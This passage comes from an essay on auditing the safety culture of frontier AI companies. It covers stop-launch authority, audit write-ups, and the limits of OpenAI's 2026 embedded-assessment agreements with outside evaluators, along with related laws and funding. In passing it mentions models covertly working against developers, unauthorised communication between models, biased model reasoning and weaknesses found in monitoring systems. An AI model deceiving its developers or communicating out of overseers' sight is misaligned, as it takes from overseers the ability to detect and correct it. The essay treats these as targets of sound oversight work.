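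The auditor should also look for limits or assumptions that changed soon after an unwelcome result. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), which applies lessons from past disasters to AI, gives an example from Silicon Valley Bank. The bank's own stress test showed that its bonds were vulnerable to a rise in interest rates. Its risk department then changed core assumptions in the model. About two and a half years later, bond losses tied to rising rates set off the run that destroyed the bank. Some such changes are honest corrections, so the auditor needs to see the reasons staff recorded at the time.

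### Who can stop a launch?

Many companies invite staff to raise concerns, but Kroll and colleagues point out that this doesn't prevent the outcome. They think prevention depends on whether the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat a concern as decisive, instead of arguing about it afresh each time.

An auditor can ask for that agreement in writing. It should state which results stop a launch and who can invoke them. The auditor then looks at each time in the past two years that someone tried to stop or delay a launch, including what that person knew, who made the final decision, and what happened to the person's career afterwards.

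It is hard to interpret a record in which nobody has ever stopped a launch. If one launch in 20 deserved to be stopped, a company with 20 launches a year would still have a 36% chance of a year in which none did. Delays and conditional approvals are more common than outright refusals, so they give the auditor more cases to examine.

Large internet companies already use a version of this, called site reliability engineering, to keep their services running. Managers agree in advance how much failure they will accept, and delay new features once a service exceeds that amount. Kroll and colleagues note that senior managers can often overrule the limit, but that doing so is deliberately burdensome and requires a written review afterwards. An auditor at an AI company could count the overrides of a safety limit and read the reviews. If there were overrides but no reviews, the limit probably did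 little to constrain managers.

Some companies may instead appoint an official critic. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which a devil's advocate had limited effect when the dissent wasn't authentic or colleagues saw it as a formality. The auditor should therefore check whether the critic has access to the evidence, is protected from retaliation, and can name at least one decision that their criticism changed.

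### Writing up the findings

In the hypothetical company, a finding might read: "The internet connection was open at the start of 7 of the 59 tests we examined. Five engineers had set up those 7 tests. The written procedure does not mention the connection, and the software store lacks three programs that engineers regularly need." This gives the condition, the evidence that it is a trap, and enough detail to fix it. The finding should also name the manager who can make the repair and describe how to test the repair.

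The auditor's report leaves out the engineers' names, because naming them would add nothing to the repair and would make their colleagues less frank with the next auditor. It should still name people who deliberately mislead the auditor. Manheim and colleagues note that financial auditors report material misrepresentations even after the company has corrected them, because one lie gives people reason to doubt the company's other claims.

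They want the same openness when a company repairs a safety failure during the audit. Brundage and colleagues expect companies to cooperate with auditors and to get a chance to fix problems before the results are published. The two positions are compatible if the company closes the connection that day and the report describes the fault and the repair. A report that listed only the remaining problems would not show that the company's own checks had missed this one.

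Under the proposal, the board would receive the full report and the public would get at least a summary. The auditor would confirm that any summary the company published was fair.

### What differs from a refinery or an airline

A refinery may run for years with much the same equipment, but an AI company can change its procedures every week. If the auditor's 59 set-ups come from eight weeks with a new version of the procedure each week, there are only about seven set-ups per version. The auditor then has just a 30% chance of seeing a fault that affects 5% of set-ups under only one version. It may be more useful to examine how the company approves changes and whether anyone checks that a change hasn't removed a defence.

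Rapid change is also one reason no standard has settled. Manheim and colleagues think standards written today are unlikely to be sufficient in a year. Brundage and colleagues write that no criteria for auditing frontier AI are universally accepted or sufficiently detailed. An auditor can still compare the company's practices with its own rules and test defences directly, but without an outside standard, a manager can more easily dismiss a finding as the auditor's opinion.

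The AI industry also has few accidents to learn from. The developers of Tripod Delta found their failure types in reports of past accidents, and AI companies have no comparable collection. Brundage and colleagues checked their list of risks against 300 recent entries in a public database of AI incidents, but their list classifies harms, such as misuse and theft, and covers little of the organisational weaknesses behind them. Tripod Delta's eleven failure types are a reasonable start, and auditors should expect to add to them.

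AI agents may do some of the work, such as building the environment or reading the logs. An auditor can't interview an agent the way they would a nurse or a pilot, because Anthropic found that its models' written reasoning about the 2026 incidents was biased. But an auditor can give an agent the same job 299 times, which no engineer would accept, and count the errors. All 299 runs would test the same agent, though, so the auditor should also try different models and some people to find out whether the task is an error trap.

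Agents can also weaken defences that look independent. If the same model builds the environment and then checks it, it may miss the same problem both times.

### Can an auditor assess a culture?

Kroll and colleagues raise a serious objection to any audit of safety culture. They argue that culture grows out of an organisation's history, habits and distribution of power, and that a company can't install it like a component to reduce risk by a predictable amount. They cite the sociologist Susan Silbey, who observed that engineers often treat culture like an operating system. In their view, culture affects which safety actions people regard as legitimate, but doesn't make those actions happen.

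If an auditor placed each company on a rung of the safety ladder, companies would have a reason to adopt the visible signs of a higher rung, such as a near-miss form, an official critic and regular premortems, in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works out why. Kroll and colleagues recommend premortems, but warn that such practices become hazards if people think they have "solved" safety.

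This is a good argument against a score or certificate for culture. It has less force against the procedure above, which mostly tests particular events and defences. An auditor doesn't need a theory of culture to check whether a connection was open, for example. Kroll and colleagues also accept that records can be crucial when people use them to work through decisions. To check whether staff used them this way, an auditor can choose a past release and trace it back to the evidence and objections recorded before the decision. If staff wrote everything afterwards and nobody disagreed, the record is probably a formality.

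Parts of a company's culture will remain hard for an auditor to see. Manheim and colleagues write that the nuclear industry distinguishes an organisation's artefacts from its stated values and its underlying assumptions. An auditor can read a checklist, which is an artefact, and hear the stated values in interviews, but has to infer the assumptions from what people do, especially when a deadline is close.

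One visit is a weak basis for that inference. Bisbey (2019), in *Safety culture*, suggests that a safety culture may develop as employees learn from the outcomes of their behaviour, given favourable conditions and consistency over time. If so, the auditor should return after six months and follow another ten near misses. The auditor still couldn't certify that the company has a culture of seeking out latent pathogens, but could report how many of the ten near misses were raised by staff without prompting, how many led to a repair, and how many of those repairs still worked.

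## Do auditors have the access and authority they would need?

The auditor in the test-environment example could sit with any engineer, read staff chat and follow a fault back to the software store. By late 2026, several outside organisations had sent evaluators, called embedded assessors, to work inside AI companies for a period with access to non-public material. Their terms let them study models closely but exclude much of the access that auditor relied on.

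On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier AI companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same with "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations.

### What the four assessors examine

| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
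|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model practises tasks for rewards | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
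| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December |

METR and OpenAI have also agreed in outline on a second assessment, of the systems that monitor models.

These are all studies of models, or of how OpenAI tests and monitors them. They could still find latent pathogens. Transluce might discover that OpenAI has no test for some kind of deception, just as the company had none for sycophancy before the GPT-4o update. But to find out why nobody had added the test, Transluce would need to examine OpenAI's staff, budgets and decisions.

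Before it signed, Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that, for many risks, a company's working rules, safeguards and habits matter as much as its model. Its examples included whether a company's monitors cover every use of a model and how the company responds to worrying behaviour. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the team will examine models' behaviour during internal use as well as in training and tests, which brings it closer to those questions than a test of the finished product would.

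Goodfire's work is the least like an audit. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares it to contract work for OpenAI. Such work may be very useful for fixing faults, but people outside the company will learn less from it.

### Who may talk to the assessors

OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo Research may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report published by Boise State Public Radio. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack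 messages.

OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. It also pointed out that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments, and said it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

The reply covers people the assessors want to meet, but not an employee who wants to tell them something without the company knowing. Airlines solved a similar problem by keeping pilots' names off the cockpit observers' forms, and NASA did so by keeping the identity of anyone who reports a mistake confidential.

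Assessors could be much more likely to hear about a problem if anyone can approach them privately, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 200 people work on a process and five of them know that something is wrong. If the company approves ten people at random to speak to the assessors, there is a 77% chance that the ten include none of the five. With 40 people, the chance is still 32%. If anyone could approach the assessors privately, and each of the five had a 30% chance of doing so, the chance of hearing from none of them would be 17%.

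When managers choose whom auditors interview, they will probably pick people who can explain the system well. Those people may know the official procedure better than the workarounds.

Slack matters too, because messages can show what people thought before an incident. An OpenAI team reportedly saw unauthorised communication between models in late May. To learn why nobody escalated it, an assessor would start with what the team wrote that week. Interviews months later would be a poor substitute because everyone now knows what happened in July.

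CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* mentions a fear that evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals, which gives companies a reason to be cautious about access. A company could reduce that risk by letting assessors search selected channels on company devices but not take copies away.

Under its agreement, Apollo also cannot publish information from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This is reasonable, since one employee may be wrong. But a company has little incentive to confirm an embarrassing fact, and the first sign of a latent pathogen may be something one person half remembers. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can at least publish the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

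### Following a lead

Auditors searching for latent pathogens often end up examining things they hadn't planned to. In the invented company, the auditor started with an open internet connection and ended with a software store that lacked three programs. An auditor with access to just the test environment would have reported only the connection.

According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce's staff can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce can take a disagreement to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or go directly to the committee. It plans to publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. This gives OpenAI some reason to grant requests, because readers would see what it refused.

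OpenAI can withhold material from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but not merely because the material is unfavourable. METR has more freedom within its chosen training run, where it can change its searches and experiments in response to what it finds. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this scope is narrower than the one METR proposed in October, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

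The materials OpenAI describes are mostly technical, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with researchers. Apollo will also see behaviour OpenAI has flagged and records of changes made during training, while METR will see monitoring records for its run. These are good sources on what a model did. To find out whether managers kept waiving a check, an auditor would also need the waivers, the decision records and the messages in which somebody objected.

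Under an earlier arrangement that gave them narrow access, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher into OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. The researchers worked on OpenAI's devices, and staff accompanied them on site. They found several weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, which is a good result for two people in three weeks. This suggests that assessors can test a particular defence without reading everyone's messages. OpenAI said it had fixed the faults affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

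The investigation of the Hugging Face breach was harder because the team had to work out what roughly a thousand agents had done, and why. Mother Jones reports that the team's three researchers had a total of six days on site. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had much worse judgement than people. Mother Jones discloses its own conflict of interest, which is that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. But the complaint that six days was too short doesn't depend on that conflict, and four months should allow far more checking by hand.

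### Who decides what the public learns?

In June 2026, METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol and disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. METR understood informally that the teams would check only for confidential information, and it changed none of its conclusions after their review. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

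OpenAI seems to have used this power lightly, but a reader can't tell whether it would never block a finding or just hasn't yet had one it badly wanted to block. The rules on what the evaluators may disclose about the restrictions are therefore almost as important as the restrictions themselves.

| Arrangement in 2026 | OpenAI's control | What evaluators may disclose |
|---|---|---|
| METR's evaluation, June | Approval of the post | METR described the approval rule |
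| METR and Redwood, July to August | A broad public summary only, with redactions | They could not independently disclose redactions |
| Apollo, November | Redaction of confidential material | How redactions affect the conclusions |
| Transluce, November | Redactions, and no results on internal-only models | Whether restrictions meaningfully affected the conclusions |

The November terms are clearly better than the summer terms. The weakest term is the ban on publishing results about internal-only models. Brundage and colleagues had warned that auditors might examine a company's main product and miss a riskier internal model. Transluce can examine one such model, but the public will not learn what it finds.

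Transluce will send its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI said in an earlier statement that the committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. Reporting to the committee is the closest the published terms come to giving an assessor authority, since Transluce can't stop a launch or order a repair itself.

OpenAI also wants time to repair faults before an assessor publishes them. This was one of seven principles it published in September, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). The delay makes sense for a security hole, because a criminal could use the information. It is harder to justify for an organisational weakness, such as engineers being afraid to delay a launch, because nobody could use that knowledge to break into the company.

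### Critics of the agreements

Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on frontier assurance, said that the assessors were getting "deep access" to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. The critics complain that this access falls short of Altman's promise, though they mostly don't dispute that it is valuable. Transluce itself wrote that its access was not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

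Mother Jones argued that an investigation can't be independent when the company approves the investigators, chooses whom they meet and sets different terms for each investigator. Some approval is hard to avoid, because any company would want to check for security risks and conflicts of interest before giving outsiders access to its models. Choosing whom the investigators meet is much more damaging, because it can change the findings even if nobody intends it to.

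Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for choosing credible organisations when nobody had forced it to, but thinks the programme fails to meet Altman's commitment. That seems right. The November agreements could work well for the narrower purpose of testing whether OpenAI would notice a deceptive model, but they are a poor basis for finding out whether staff have stopped reporting something.

### The dismissed researchers

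OpenAI's dismissal of three employees who worked on safety, reported in October 2026, made candour a more pressing concern. All three later said they were worried that the company was retreating from its promise on embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face breach. He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to quietly walk back.

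In a Fortune opinion article, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) treats the dismissals as evidence that self-policing is dangerous. Koch helps whistleblowers at AI companies, so he is not neutral, though he probably hears from more frightened employees than most people do. Boise State Public Radio's report describes the researchers' concerns but includes no explanation from OpenAI for the dismissals, so it doesn't establish whether the three lost their jobs because of those concerns, a rule breach, or something else.

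Colleagues' candour may depend less on the real reason than on what they believe it was. Even if OpenAI had an excellent reason that employment law or courtesy prevents it from explaining, the next employee to work with outside investigators would still know that a predecessor had been dismissed, and might answer only the question asked. This is a guess about how people react, but it is plausible because Boeing's 2016 survey found that some employees were afraid to report pressure.

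OpenAI employees can also raise concerns through an anonymous reporting line, introduced in 2024, and the company's policy recognises their right to report to government agencies. The policy distinguishes raising a concern from revealing trade secrets. An employee who wants to show an assessor an internal document could find it hard to tell which they would be doing, and just culture depends on people knowing where such boundaries are. OpenAI could state in writing that nobody will be disciplined for an honest conversation with an assessor. The assessors could then ask staff anonymously whether they believe that assurance.

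### Anthropic's programme

Amodei promised outside evaluators at Anthropic access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams, and the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could still redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but could not remove a finding because it was unfavourable. Krywko reports these terms in the Scientific American article *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

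Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that anyone who reserves a right to redact has "already lost the game". That seems too strong, since an auditor who found an unrepaired security hole shouldn't publish how to find it. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards made the better objection that redaction decisions will be political and commercial rather than technical. An outside referee who could see the unredacted text would help.

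As written, Anthropic's offer is broader than the terms OpenAI agreed to in November. Outsiders have also begun to publish on the company. NPR linked to a METR assessment, dated 5 November, of how much AI is accelerating research at Anthropic, and reported that its findings had prompted concern. Publication of an uncomfortable report is better evidence that outsiders have a right to publish than a promise is. But the assessment was about the acceleration of research, and a search for latent pathogens would have to examine much more.

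An assessor with the same access and contacts as a company's risk team could have the same blind spots, because the risk team itself may not know where the problems are. More generous access wouldn't remove this limit. NASA's senior officials had every right to know about the waivers for Challenger's booster joint, but nobody told them.

METR tried a wider approach with several companies at once for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR designed the exercise to assess companies rather than individual models, and to run periodically rather than when a model is released. The companies again approved which non-public information METR could disclose. This is closer to an audit of an organisation, but METR relied on what the companies supplied.

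### What the law requires

All of these arrangements are voluntary, so a company could withdraw or agree to a narrower scope next time. The law covers some organisational conditions but rarely requires an outsider to examine them.

| Measure | Status | Outside examination |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, supports binding duties in the AI Act | Independent evaluation of models, with exceptions |
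| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Companies describe how they use third parties |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Follows California's general approach |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Audits start in 2028 | Annual audits |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Independent assessment of safety controls |

The EU code comes closest to addressing safety culture. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter commit to promoting a healthy risk culture. The code's examples of good signs include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and internal reporting channels that people use. An auditor could check both. But the code's provision for independent external evaluators covers models, so a company can sign without letting any outside auditor ask its staff whether they feel able to raise concerns.

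SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including their internal governance practices, and to report critical safety incidents to the state. It doesn't require them to hire an auditor. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), the law relies on companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence because they know most about the technology, while government bodies verify what they claim. The report also argues that California still needs to strengthen its system of evaluation and assessment.

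SB 53 also protects certain employees from retaliation when they report a serious danger to the public. This could help with a known, alarming problem, but it is less suited to latent pathogens, which often look trivial before an accident. An engineer who complains that the software store lacks three programs, for example, would struggle to show that this threatened a catastrophe.

Illinois's annual audits could matter more, depending on what the auditors check. If they check only whether the company followed its own published framework, they may repeat the mistake of the auditors who recorded that an insecticide plant had gas detectors. If they can test the defences and interview staff, they could carry out much of the procedure in the previous section. The first audits are also not due until 2028, which is a long time in an industry where procedures can change every week.

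Two Californian bills, described here in their 2025 versions, dealt with AI auditors. SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI developers. Certified developers would have received some legal protection, giving companies a reason to seek certification but also to look for the least demanding certifier. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given people a way to report auditors' misconduct. Legislators often amend or drop such bills, so these versions show possible approaches rather than current law.

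The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September 2026, covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Internal controls are a promising subject because they include who approves what and who checks it. OpenAI has said that its November agreements support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If model assessments are enough to satisfy those commitments, a company could meet them without anyone examining how it makes decisions.

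### Who pays, and who could do the work?

An auditor who depends on the company for income has a reason to be lenient. Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot, although OpenAI will cover computing costs and provide devices and workspace. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, while companies have provided access to models and free use of them.

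Refusing payment removes one conflict of interest, but an evaluator still needs the company's permission to come back and might not be invited again after a harsh report. Relying on nonprofits that charge no fees also limits how much auditing can be done. Brundage and colleagues estimated that a moderate-assurance audit (AAL-2) would cost $1 million or more, and someone would have to fund one for every company. One solution would be for companies to pay into a common fund and for a public body to choose the auditors, so that auditors wouldn't depend on the company they audit for payment or future access.

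The prospect of an acquisition can also create a conflict of interest. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests independence, but an assessor has more at stake than its fee if the company it assesses might want to buy it. OpenAI's assessment protocols include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts.

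Spending months inside a company can also change how auditors see it. Chiodo described auditors who get a badge and a desk, enjoy Friday drinks with the staff, and then find it difficult to criticise people who have almost become friends. Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". But an engineer may also mention an awkward workaround over those drinks. Sending a different team every year, with one member staying on to explain what the last team found, might keep some of the trust while limiting the friendships.

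There is also a shortage of people to do the audits. Apollo is studying a single subject with six assessors over four months, which is 24 person-months of work. Doing the same at six companies every year would occupy 12 people full-time, and covering more subjects would take more. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs someone to match every role in the development team, because nobody can audit a role they don't understand. People with that knowledge are also the ones AI companies most want to hire.

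Searching for latent pathogens also takes skills that a model evaluator may never have practised, such as interviewing a nervous engineer or noticing that two departments each rely on the other's check. Investigators from aviation, nuclear power and medicine have those skills, but few know how a frontier AI company works. Almost nobody has had the chance to learn both, because safety audits of AI companies as organisations are still uncommon. Adding one experienced accident investigator to a team such as Apollo's would be a cheap way to start, provided OpenAI let the investigator choose whom to interview.
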